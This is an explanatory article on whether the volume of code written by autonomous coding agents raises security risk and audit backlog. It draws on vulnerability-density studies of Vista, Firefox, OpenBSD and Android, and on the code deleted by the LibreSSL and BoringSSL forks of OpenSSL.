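# Code volume from autonomous coding agents as a security and audit liability

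## Why more code could mean more security risk

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Given a task such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, the agent changes the code, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It may also write tests, documentation and configuration files. Agents can produce all this faster than people can read it, and some of it is not needed for the task. Whether the unneeded material makes software easier to attack or harder to audit is an open question.

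Programmers usually measure code volume in lines. A patch is a set of changes to existing code. *SWE-World* (2026), which describes a way of training coding agents, represents a patch as a set of line-level modifications that the agent submits when it has finished. A pull request is a patch submitted for review, which someone with the authority to do so may then merge into the project. Churn is the number of lines that people or agents add, change or delete over a period, often relative to the size of the file or system. Churn can be high even when volume stays the same. If an agent rewrites 5,000 lines of a 50,000-line program without lengthening it, the program contains 5,000 lines that nobody has checked in their new form.

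A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner meant to forbid, such as revealing another customer's records. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities. Researchers compare systems of different sizes by their vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand or million lines of code.

Unneeded code here means changed code that a developer can revert while a stated check, such as the task's tests, still passes. Which code counts as unneeded therefore depends on the check. A line that guards against malformed input will look unneeded if no test sends malformed input.

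### How much agents write, and what their training rewards

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of agent-drafted pull requests in September at 110 million, about six times the March number. The figures are GitHub's own and accompany its yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). They imply that roughly 90 million pull requests started without an agent in March and fewer than 165 million in September, so agents have probably added to human output more than they have replaced it.

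Other counts have risen as steeply. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers and their agents pushed code to GitHub (uploaded finished changes) 17.9 billion times in a year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits, the individual saved changes that make up a push, rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month, while merged pull requests rose fourfold.

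These figures are counts of events, though, and an event can contain one line or ten thousand. An agent that saves its work every few minutes will generate many commits with little in each. This could explain why commits grew faster than merged requests, but so could agents starting a lot of work that nobody merges. The figures show that activity has grown enormously, but not how many lines of code it produced or how many of those lines anyone needed.

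The way developers train agents is one reason to suspect surplus code. After a model has learned from existing text and code, its developers train it on programming tasks using reinforcement learning. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the "standard recipe" in *CodeLift*, is 1 if the final patch passes every hidden test and 0 if it fails any. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes another training method, uses the same rule with two sorts of test. Some tests fail before the change and must pass after it, which shows that the agent did what the task asked. The rest already pass and must still pass after the change, so an agent that breaks an existing feature earns nothing.

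This score does not depend on the size of the fix. A five-line fix and a five-hundred-line fix both earn 1 if they pass. The agent is therefore free to write more code than it needs, but the score does not directly reward it for doing so. Extra code might still help it pass tests it cannot see. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair bugs, is an exception because it subtracts a penalty for large edits.

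As with code size, the reward used to train an agent may not account for security. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, lists security and readability among the aims that a reward can combine into a single number, alongside correctness and efficiency. But if the reward depends only on test results, a vulnerability doesn't lower it unless a test triggers the vulnerability.

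### The argument and its roots

Put in order, the case for treating code volume as a security problem runs like this:

1. Agents write more code than people would have written in their place, by taking on more tasks or by using more lines for each.
2. More code holds more flaws, and some of the flaws are vulnerabilities.
3. Attackers can reach some of those vulnerabilities.
4. Reviewers, with whatever tools they have, cannot check all the code.
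5. Reachable vulnerabilities therefore survive into software that people use.

More code means more risk only if the argument's premises are all true of the same code. Agents could, for example, write huge numbers of flawed throwaway scripts that outsiders can't reach, while reviewers skip those scripts and read every line of internet-facing code. There would then be more flaws, and more code than anyone could read, but attackers would be no better off.

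The worry that more code could mean more security risk is much older than language models. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing the parts of a computer system that control access to information. One of them, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, a later review, sums this up by noting that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

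An error that opens an improper way into a system will not show up in normal use, because users normally do not try improper ways in. Somebody has to look for the error, for example by reading the software line by line, which only works if the software is small and simple. More generally, a developer can show that a feature works by demonstrating it, but showing that nobody can misuse the system would require anticipating every possible threat.

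The tests used to score an agent's patch mostly check that the new feature and the old ones work under normal use. A patch can pass all of them and still let one customer read another's invoices if no test tries to open those invoices from the wrong account. The tests therefore do not replace the reading of code that Saltzer and Schroeder thought necessary, and larger patches require more reading.

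In "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended economy of mechanism, which means keeping a design small and simple, for any part of a system. They emphasized it for protection mechanisms such as password checks and file permissions, so it would be a stretch to cite them for the view that every extra line is a hazard. Their argument applies more strongly to a thousand surplus lines in login code than to a thousand in a routine that draws charts. Their principle of least privilege can also reduce how much code an auditor has to read without reducing how much code there is. Each program gets only the access it needs, and if few programs hold a dangerous permission, an auditor worried about that permission has few programs to read.

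### Attack surface

A line count does not show how much of the code an attacker can reach. Security researchers call the parts of a system that an attacker can reach with input or requests its attack surface. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposes comparing two versions of a system by counting the opportunities each offers an attacker, rather than counting bugs in the code or published vulnerability reports. According to the paper, the more opportunities a version exposes, the more likely it is to be a target.

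Jeannette Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata later developed a way to calculate the attack surface. The analyst lists three kinds of resources that an attacker could use to cause damage: methods (the pieces of code that take data in from outside or send it out), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each resource is weighted by the ratio of the damage an attacker could do through it to the effort needed to gain access to it. A method that runs with full administrator rights has a higher weight than one without them, since an attacker who takes it over can do more. The attack surface measurement is the total of these weights across the methods, channels and data items.

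By this measure, 3,000 new lines that format a report may add nothing if they open no new way in, while ten lines that let anyone on the internet fetch records from a database add a lot. This is a useful corrective to counting lines, but it does not replace counting vulnerabilities, because it includes ways in whether or not there is a flaw behind them. The formatting code may also well process text that arrived through an old entry point, and an attacker could then reach a flaw in that code even though the surface has not grown.

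### A model and a worked example

Two pieces of arithmetic put the argument into a form that evidence can test:

**expected reachable vulnerabilities = lines of code × vulnerability density × share reachable**

**audit backlog = lines written − lines checked**

The first formula describes a system at one moment, while the backlog accumulates over time. Because the backlog counts lines written, it includes lines that replace existing code as well as lines that expand the codebase.

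Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that a system has 100,000 lines of code with 0.5 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and that attackers can reach one in five of them. That makes 50 vulnerabilities, 10 of them reachable. Now suppose agents double the system's size, under three different assumptions about the code they add.

| Case | Lines | Vulnerabilities | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
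| Original system | 100,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Doubled, added code has the same density | 200,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Doubled, added code has half the density | 200,000 | 75 | 15 |
| Doubled, added code is unreachable | 200,000 | 100 | 10 |

Suppose a codebase doubles in size and the new code is as reachable as the old. Even if the new code is better, with half the vulnerability density, the system has 50% more reachable vulnerabilities than before. If attackers cannot reach the new code, the risk does not change, but an auditor who does not know this has twice as much code to read.

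An attacker often needs only one way in, so one measure of risk is the chance that a system has at least one reachable vulnerability. If vulnerabilities occur independently, that chance is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number. When n is 10, the chance is already close to 100%, so doubling n to 20 barely changes it, though it gives defenders more to repair and attackers more to choose from. For a 2,000-line tool at the same rates, n is 0.2 and the chance is about 18%; doubling the tool's size raises it to about 33%. By this measure, surplus code may do the most damage to the small, carefully kept components that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

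If a team can read 4,000 lines of code a day and its agents write 10,000, the backlog of unread code grows by 6,000 lines a day. After twenty working days it reaches 120,000 lines, more than the whole original system. If this code has the same density of vulnerabilities and the same share are reachable, it contains 60 vulnerabilities, and an attacker could reach 12 of them. To stop the backlog growing, the organisation needs two and a half times as much reading capacity, or agents that write 60% less code.

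Reviewers can also miss vulnerabilities in the code they read. In this example, the agents introduce five vulnerabilities a day, two of them in code that the team reads. If the team finds half of those, it catches one and four remain. Even if it found both, the three in unreviewed code would remain. Better reviewing therefore helps only up to a point, because most of the code is never reviewed.

That conclusion assumes that the team picks which code to read at random. If attackers can reach a fifth of the new code, and the team knows which fifth, it has only 2,000 lines a day to read and will have time left over. But working out which lines an attacker can reach is itself a large part of an audit. Automated tools may also shrink the backlog, since code can count as checked without a human reading it. Still, GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* acknowledges that the rapid rise in contributions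 has put pressure on several open-source communities, and the company now lets projects limit how many pull requests some users can have open.

### Where the argument can fail

Vulnerability density may fall as systems grow. Large programs contain a lot of repetitive, simple code, and if agents mostly add code of that sort, the new lines might be safer than the old ones. But for the number of vulnerabilities to stay the same when a system doubles in size, density must halve, which means the added lines must contain no vulnerabilities. A smaller decline in density only slows the increase. For example, if density is inversely proportional to the square root of size, doubling the code multiplies the number of vulnerabilities by about 1.4. Measured density can also be misleading because people can count only the vulnerabilities they have found, so a program that grows faster than people search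 it will seem to be getting safer per line.

Code size may also be the wrong thing to measure. *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) reviews research on whether complex code is less secure. Some of the studies it covers found a link, while others concluded that none holds in general. The kinds of complexity it discusses include the number of interconnected subsystems, the number of loops and branches, and how hard the code is for a person to understand, none of which is a line count. A programmer can pack a dozen decisions into a few cryptic lines, and an agent told to be brief could do the same, producing a shorter patch that takes more time to check.

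Adding code can also reduce risk when the code is protective. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 lines of input checks to the 100,000-line system, and the checks cut the number of old vulnerabilities that attackers can reach from 10 to 5. At the usual density, the new lines introduce one vulnerability, and it is fair to count it as reachable because input checks handle data from outside. That leaves 6 reachable vulnerabilities, so risk falls by 40% even though the system has grown. This case is realistic, since Alenezi and Zarour list insufficient input validation among the persistent causes of insecure software.

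Tests add less security risk than product code because they can expose flaws and usually do not ship, so an attacker cannot get at them. But they still take time to read, and a reviewer who skips them cannot know whether they test anything.

Finally, a project can get smaller by moving its risk into outside code. If a developer replaces 200 lines with one call to an outside library, the line count drops, but the program now depends on perhaps 50,000 lines that other people wrote and may or may not maintain. According to Alenezi and Zarour, developers build 80–90% of applications with open-source components. They also cite research in which one in eighteen open-source components downloaded in 2017 had a known vulnerability. Home-made code is not necessarily better, because a widely used library has many more people looking for its flaws, and one repair can serve everybody who uses it. An agent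 that writes its own version of the same function in forty projects may leave forty copies to repair. A comparison of line counts that leaves out dependencies can therefore be wrong about whether risk rose or fell.

### What kind of study would test each step

Controlled experiments can test whether agents write more code than a task needs. Researchers can give the same tasks to several agents and to people, hold the tests fixed and compare the patches, or they can remove pieces of an agent's patch until a test fails. The results apply only to those tasks and tests, so researchers also need to study real projects before and after they adopt agents, alongside similar projects that don't adopt them. This comparison could overstate the agents' effect if a team adopted them because it already planned to build a lot.

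A natural way to test whether more code holds more flaws is to compare size or churn with recorded vulnerabilities across many files or versions of a program. Such studies can be very large, but they are observational. A big file usually does more, has been around longer, and may attract more scrutiny, and any of these could produce the correlation. Cases in which a project deleted code come closer to isolating a cause, although maintainers seldom choose what to delete at random.

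To assess reachability, an investigator starts with a published vulnerability, finds the change that introduced it, establishes whether an agent wrote that change, and asks whether an outsider could have exploited it. This provides the most direct evidence of harm, but it covers only vulnerabilities that someone found and disclosed. A count of vulnerabilities in agent-written code also means little without knowing how much code the agents wrote and how many vulnerabilities people leave in a comparable amount.

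Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting known flaws in patches of different lengths and counting how many the reviewers or their tools catch. They need records from real projects to find out how many pull requests anyone reads at all.

The remaining step, survival, is the hardest to test and matters most. The best experiment would have agents do the same work twice, once as usual and once after being instructed or trained to write less code, then give equally skilled attackers equal time on both versions. If the smaller version passed the same tests and attackers found fewer reachable vulnerabilities in it, the result would strongly support the whole argument. A reduction in lines alone would show that agents can write less code, but not that doing so improves security.

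## Code size, churn and vulnerabilities before coding agents

Researchers were comparing code size and churn with recorded bugs and vulnerabilities long before coding agents existed, so the claim that more code holds more flaws is easier to check than the rest of the argument. In these studies of human-written code, larger and more heavily changed files had more recorded vulnerabilities. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from size itself.

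### Correlations with size and churn

*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) examined the binaries (compiled programs and libraries) of Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. It counted a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft had changed it in a security update after release. The public record listed 66 Vista vulnerabilities by April 2009. The paper reports the Spearman rank correlation between each measure of a binary and its number of vulnerabilities, which is 1 if both rank the binaries in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.28 for total lines of code, 0.25 for total churn and 0.29, the highest, for the number of times engineers had edited the binary.

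These correlations are small by the usual convention, but vulnerabilities are so rare that a large correlation was hardly possible. If all of the largest 5% of binaries had vulnerabilities and no others did, size would perfectly predict which binaries were vulnerable. The rank correlation would still be only about 0.38, because the other 95% would tie at zero vulnerabilities.

*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) studied two open-source projects, the Firefox browser, with over two million lines of code, and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, with over three million. In each project, fewer than 1.4% of the files had a known vulnerability. The study computed 28 measures for each file, covering its size and complexity, its churn, and who had worked on it. In each project, 27 of the 28 differed significantly between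 vulnerable files and the rest. In Firefox, the typical vulnerable file was longer and had changed more often, and more developers had worked on it.

Two members of that team, Yonghee Shin and Laurie Williams, had found weaker evidence in 2008 when they studied individual functions in Mozilla's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. The correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities was at most 0.30. But the vulnerable functions were more complex on average than the functions with ordinary bugs, which suggests that complexity is linked to vulnerabilities in particular, not just to bugs in general.

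Churn predicts defects much better when researchers divide it by code size, though the best-known result concerns all defects, not just vulnerabilities. Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack. The code had 45 million lines in 2,465 binaries. For each binary, they recorded how many lines programmers had added, changed or deleted between the two versions, how many files the edits touched and how many weeks the work took. A regression on these raw totals explained about 5% of the variation in defects per thousand lines between binaries, while a regression on eight ratios, such as churned lines divided by total lines, explained 81%. When they fitted the ratio model to two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict the remaining third, the predicted and actual defect densities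 had a rank correlation of 0.93.

Some of that strength probably comes from arithmetic. Defect density and the share of churned lines are both divided by the binary's line count, so a tiny binary with a few edits and a few bugs scores high on both. Bugs may also cause churn, since a service pack contains many repairs and the binaries with the most bugs need the most repairs.

The raw totals predicted poorly, but that doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because Nagappan and Ball were predicting defects *per thousand lines*. If large and small binaries have about the same defect density, size will not predict density, but a binary twice the size will still have about twice as many defects. Their result is compatible with equal density but does not establish it.

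All of these comparisons take a file or binary as it stands, whereas *When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) examined the commits that contributed the vulnerable code. It traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server by hand to 124 commits over 17 years. Those commits had more than twice as much churn on average as other commits, even relative to the amount of code. A commit was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to the code.

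The size difference that Meneely and colleagues found comes closer to showing cause, since the churn and the flaw arrive in the same commit. But it doesn't show that large commits have more flaws per line. Suppose there are 90 commits of 10 lines and 10 commits of 100 lines, and every line is equally likely to contain a flaw. The average commit has 19 lines. The ten big commits will contain more than half the flaws because they contain more than half the lines, and the average size of a commit that introduced a flaw will be about 57 lines, three times the overall average. So a constant rate of flaws per line could produce the size difference. A constant rate is enough to support the argument about volume, since twice the lines would then bring roughly twice the flaws. But the size difference isn't evidence for or against splitting the same work into smaller commits.

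### Choosing which files to audit

An auditor who cannot read everything can use these correlations to decide what to read first. The auditor labels each file in past releases as vulnerable or not, computes its size, churn and other measures, and fits a model that predicts the label from those measures. Shin and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each measure by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the file is vulnerable. The model flags any file with a probability above 0.5. For Firefox, they fitted the model on earlier releases and tested it on the next one, which is how a real project would have to use it.

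Take a project with 11,000 files, 80 of them vulnerable, and a model that flags 2,640 files, including 68 of the vulnerable ones. Three figures describe how well it did:

- **Recall** is the share of vulnerable files that the model flags: 68 of 80, or 85%. The other 12 files go unread.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of clean files that it flags: 2,572 of 10,920, or about 24%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable: 68 of 2,640, or under 3%.

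The number of vulnerable files is invented, but the percentages are close to what Shin and colleagues found for one Firefox release. Across both projects, their models using all three kinds of measure found over 80% of the known vulnerable files with under 25% false positives, but precision was below 5% for every model. An engineer who read one file a day, every day, would take more than seven years to read 2,640 files.

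The flagged files were also long. In that Firefox release, the combined model flagged 24% of the files, which held 89% of the vulnerabilities but also about 60% of the lines. The flagged code therefore had about five times as many known vulnerabilities per line as the rest, a much smaller difference than the one per file.

Models that used only size and complexity did far worse. An auditor following them would have read just 6 or 7% fewer lines than one who found the same number of vulnerabilities by picking files at random. The models flagged big, complicated files, which had many vulnerabilities mostly because they had many lines. This is good evidence that vulnerabilities grow roughly in proportion to code size. Models based on churn and developer history would have saved the auditor about 30% of the lines, so those measures added information beyond size.

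Zimmermann and colleagues found the reverse trade-off on Vista. In the best cases, about two-thirds of the binaries their models flagged were vulnerable, but no model built on size, churn or similar measures typically found more than a fifth of the vulnerable binaries. Much of the difference from the Firefox results probably comes from how the two teams trained their models. Shin and colleagues discarded clean files until they had equal numbers of clean and vulnerable ones, so their model gave files higher probabilities and flagged more of them. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the true proportions, and few binaries reached a predicted probability of 0.5. The Vista models are still useful to an auditor with time to read ten binaries, despite their low recall, because between 42% and 62% of their ten highest-ranked binaries were vulnerable.

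Later studies report much higher scores, but some of the improvement comes from the way they measure. *Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) predicted which classes in Firefox 43 were vulnerable from their size, their complexity and how they depend on one another. (A class is a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it.) The best model had 91% precision and 90% recall on a test sample in which half the classes were vulnerable. In Firefox itself, 616 of 6,835 classes were vulnerable. With the same recall and false positive rate (9%), the model would flag about 556 vulnerable classes and 571 clean ones there, a precision of 49%.

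| Study and measures | Unit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, combined measures, one Firefox release | File | Over 85% | Under 3% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, organisational measures | Binary | Just under 20% | 67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, what each binary depends on | Binary | 40% | 60% |
| Wei and colleagues, half-vulnerable sample | Class | 90% | 91% |
| The same model at Firefox's true proportion (calculated) | Class | 90% | 49% |

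For the model in the third row, Zimmermann and colleagues used only a list of the other components that each binary used, with no data on size or churn. It found twice as many vulnerable binaries as the best of the size and churn models, with slightly lower precision. Their explanation is that a binary's dependencies indicate what it does. For example, binaries that connect to the internet share some components, and attackers look for flaws in those binaries.

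### Is it size, or something that comes with size?

In *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) found a size effect strong enough to call into question earlier results linking measures of software design to faults. Researchers had found, for example, that classes which depend on many other classes tend to have more faults. But a long class has more room for both references to other classes and faults, so the two could be correlated even if dependence did no harm. Researchers can account for this by comparing classes of similar size or including size in the regression. According to Tahir and Xiao (2021), a second study in 2014 also found that class size confounds most of these measures, and both studies recommend always controlling for it.

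Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, argued that class size is not a confounder. A confounder must causally precede the variable whose effect it distorts, but developers can measure many features of a design before any code exists. On this view, a tangled design may lead to longer code, which then has more faults. Controlling for size would therefore remove part of the design's real effect on faults from the estimate.

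Both sides can be right about different questions, and neither position undermines the view that code volume matters. El Emam and colleagues argue that line count explains the apparent link between design measures and faults, while Evanco argues that line count is one of the routes by which bad design leads to faults. These studies measure faults of all kinds, however, so the result applies to vulnerabilities only by analogy.

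Size has its own confounders, including what the code does. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, breaks down vulnerabilities by module in Firefox and in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. In OpenBSD, the core kernel directory had the most vulnerabilities, but the small program that lets one user act as another had the highest density. That fits Saltzer and Schroeder's special concern for code that controls access.

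Du, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *LEOPARD*, tried to separate complexity from riskier features. They sorted the functions of 11 programs into groups of equal complexity, based on the number of paths and loops. Within each group they ranked functions by features such as how much they manipulate memory addresses directly. The top 20% of functions included 74% of the vulnerable ones, so functions of equal complexity differ a lot in risk. Size still affects the ranking, because it adds up counts of features and longer functions have more of them. Most predictors are never tested on finding new bugs, but the researchers used these rankings to find 22 in real programs, including eight vulnerabilities.

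Scrutiny is harder to deal with. Large, frequently changed files may have more recorded vulnerabilities only because more people search them, and a regression on size and churn cannot correct for search effort that nobody recorded. Croft, Xie and Babar (2021), in *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, reviewed 61 papers and identified 16 kinds of problem with the data they used. Known vulnerabilities are few, reports of them are inconsistent, and organisations are reluctant to publish what they know.

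### New code and old code

Agents mostly add new code to projects that already have a lot of old code, so it matters whether new or old code is more dangerous. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities in OpenBSD to the version that introduced it, across fifteen versions and seven and a half years. In the last version, 61% of the lines were unchanged since the first. The first version already contained 62% of the vulnerabilities, roughly in proportion to the amount of old code.

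The study also tested whether versions with more new or altered lines introduced more vulnerabilities. The rank correlation was 0.53 but not statistically significant. Only eight versions were old enough to include, so the test could have missed a strong relationship, and its result is not evidence that volume has no effect.

Pooling the versions is more informative. The first version had 10.1 million lines and 59 vulnerabilities reported within four years of its release, or 5.8 per million lines. The next seven versions together added or changed about 5.8 million lines and had 36 vulnerabilities reported within four years, or 6.2 per million, which is nearly the same rate. Individual versions varied widely. One had no reported vulnerabilities in 400,000 new lines, while another had 21 per million within four years. That version introduced encryption software, which is easy to get wrong and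 attracts people looking for flaws. Some of the line counts are also too high, because renaming a file made all its lines look new.

Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox. Overall vulnerability density fell in almost every OpenBSD release and showed a similar pattern in Firefox. The density in newly added code fluctuated, and the researchers saw no sign that today's developers reliably write more secure code. The systems improved because people kept finding and fixing flaws in existing code.

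Finding and fixing vulnerabilities takes time. Ozment and Schechter found that at least 2.6 years passed before people had reported half of the known vulnerabilities in OpenBSD's original code. Shi and colleagues measured the time from the release that introduced a vulnerability to its patch, and found a median of 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 for Firefox. One in ten OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years. These estimates are conservative because the researchers dated each flaw by the newest line that the patch changed. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022) estimated lifetimes across a wider range of open-source projects and found an average of over four years, from about two in the Chromium browser to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so about the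 same fraction of the remaining flaws disappears each year.

In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google concluded from this that, if flaws decay exponentially, code that has been in use for five years should have 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure uses the lifetimes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, and the higher one uses lifetimes observed in Android and Chromium. Vander Stoep and Rebert calculated the range from these lifetimes rather than counting flaws in old and new code directly. The lifetimes also cover only vulnerabilities that people eventually found, and flaws that nobody ever finds don't decay.

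If the calculation is even roughly right, how fast a codebase grows affects its risk per line as well as its size. Suppose flaws last four years on average and nobody rewrites old code. In a project that has long grown by 10% a year, the average line is fairly old, and vulnerability density settles at about 28% of the density in new code. At 50% a year, it settles at about 62%. The faster-growing project has more than twice as many vulnerabilities per line, even though its developers write equally good code. Even this estimate assumes that people find flaws just as quickly when there is far more code to search.

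New code can look safer than it is. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) describes a "honeymoon" period between a software release and the discovery of its first vulnerability, and attributes it to attackers not yet knowing the software. A low count of vulnerabilities in recently written code may mean only that the code is still in this period.

### Whether language matters more than line count

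Many serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. The Rust language prevents most of these errors unless a programmer switches off its checks. Google now writes much of its new Android code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Vander Stoep and Rebert report that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google did not need to rewrite the old code to achieve this drop, which fits the idea that old code gets safer as people repair it.

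*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++ code. Android's roughly five million lines of Rust had produced one, or 0.2 per million lines, and Google fixed it before release.

The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single case. But its standard 95% upper limit is about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A fairer objection is that the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Accounting for that could shrink the ratio considerably, but a large gap would remain.

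For memory-safety flaws, language matters far more than line count, so replacing a thousand lines of C with ten thousand lines of Rust would be worthwhile. But Rust does not stop a program from showing one customer another customer's invoices, and Shi and colleagues list access-control errors, information leaks and malicious scripts in web pages among Firefox's common vulnerabilities. A team whose agents write Python or JavaScript already has memory safety, so recommending a memory-safe language does not help it. For the remaining flaws, it still has to worry about how much code there is.

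Language is also only part of why projects differ. OpenBSD and Firefox both consist largely of C and C++, yet Shi and colleagues found that Firefox's vulnerability density was almost ten times OpenBSD's. Densities from different studies are even harder to compare. Ozment and Schechter counted 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of OpenBSD, and Google's figure for Android's C and C++ is about 150 times that. Android's code may well be worse, but Google can also count flaws its own staff found, and the two teams used different counting rules. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the vulnerabilities in agent-written code by multiplying its line count by another project's density.

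### Applying the results to agents

The most robust finding to apply to coding agents is that the number of vulnerabilities grows roughly in proportion to code size. This pattern appears in the Firefox complexity models and the pooled OpenBSD versions, and a constant number of vulnerabilities per line would also explain the findings on large commits in Apache. If agents double the size of a project, in the same language and for the same kind of work, the number of vulnerabilities should roughly double too. This assumes that agent-written lines are about as risky as human-written ones, which studies of human-written code cannot test.

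The results for churn carry over less well to agents. Human programmers rewrite a file repeatedly when the requirements keep changing or nobody quite understands the code, but an agent can rewrite a file ten times in an afternoon for neither reason. Some of the other warning signs concern the programmers themselves. In Vista, the number of engineers who had worked on a binary and then left the company was almost as good a predictor as its size. In the Red Hat kernel, the number of developers who had changed a file was the only measure that regularly met Shin and colleagues' standard for a useful predictor on its own. An agent that starts each task without any memory of the project may also resemble the newcomers who were twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability in Apache, but this is a guess that only data on agents can settle.

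A predictor trained on the old patterns could fail for more mundane reasons. If every commit in a project goes through one agent account, the developer count for each file drops to one, and the model will rate the files as safer. If agents change most files every week, churn no longer singles out a few of them. Shin and colleagues saw a similar failure without agents when their models did worse on one Firefox release. They think this happened because the number of vulnerable files jumped after two releases with few. A project with agents would need to retrain its predictor on its own recent history. Researchers are still collecting data on how changes go wrong, and *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) assembles 76 commits that brought back vulnerabilities.

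Even an accurate predictor does not show whether shortening the flagged files would make them safer. A long file may be risky because it handles untrusted input, which it would still do after being shortened. Removing code and measuring the change in vulnerabilities is a better test of whether code size causes them.

Finally, these studies count all code alike, whether or not the project needed it. People seldom write hundreds of unneeded lines because writing takes effort. That effort doesn't limit agents, and their surplus may be unusual code, such as functions that nothing calls or checks for conditions that never arise. Code that never runs should add fewer exploitable flaws per line than average, but a second copy of a login routine could add more.

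## What happened when code was removed

If code volume causes vulnerabilities, deleting code should remove some of them. The closest thing to a test came by accident in 2014, when two teams cut the same encryption library by very different amounts.

### OpenSSL and its two smaller copies

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's private memory. Up to 66% of websites were vulnerable. Two teams responded by forking OpenSSL, which means copying its code and developing the copy separately. The OpenBSD developers made LibreSSL to replace OpenSSL, and Google made BoringSSL for internal use.

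OpenSSL had about 269,000 lines of C and C++ when the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in April 2014. By the end of June, the LibreSSL team had deleted roughly 60,000 of them from its copy, mostly code for particular operating systems and compilers, plus a few outdated protocols such as SSLv2. Google deleted about 180,000 from its own copy, keeping only what its Chromium browser and Android needed.

In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), Blessing, Specter and Weitzner collected 59 vulnerabilities that predated the forks but that OpenSSL patched only after both forks had come out. They checked whether each fork still contained the flawed code on 11 July 2014. The fork teams presumably knew about few if any of these flaws, so they could not have chosen what to delete with them in mind. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

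| Fork | Share of code deleted | Vulnerabilities removed | Per 1,000 deleted lines | Per 1,000 kept lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 15 of 59 (25%) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| BoringSSL | 70% | 24 of 59 (41%) | 0.13 | 0.39 |

LibreSSL's result is about what one would expect if vulnerabilities were spread evenly through the code. With an even spread, BoringSSL's deletions would have removed about 40 of the 59 vulnerabilities, but they removed far fewer. Blessing and colleagues describe the relationship as linear, but the code Google deleted had only a third as many known vulnerabilities per line as the code it kept.

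One explanation is that the indispensable parts of an encryption library are also the risky ones. In *Cryptography in the Wild*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2024) found that over a third of the vulnerabilities in such libraries were in the code for SSL/TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, which a fork must keep to be useful. Alternatively, people may search the popular parts more thoroughly, in which case the deleted code had more flaws than anyone recorded. Either way, the deletions helped, but the benefit per line fell as forks removed more code.

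The comparison probably makes the forks look slightly better than they are. All 59 vulnerabilities come from OpenSSL's own list, so any flaw that Google's engineers introduced while reorganising the remaining code would not appear. A vulnerability also counted as removed if the team had rewritten the code instead of deleting it.

Still, this is far better than comparing official vulnerability counts, which greatly understate how many vulnerabilities affected the forks. Of the 59 vulnerabilities, 44 affected LibreSSL and 35 affected BoringSSL, but from 2010 to 2020 the public catalogue listed only six CVEs for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL, compared with 153 for OpenSSL.

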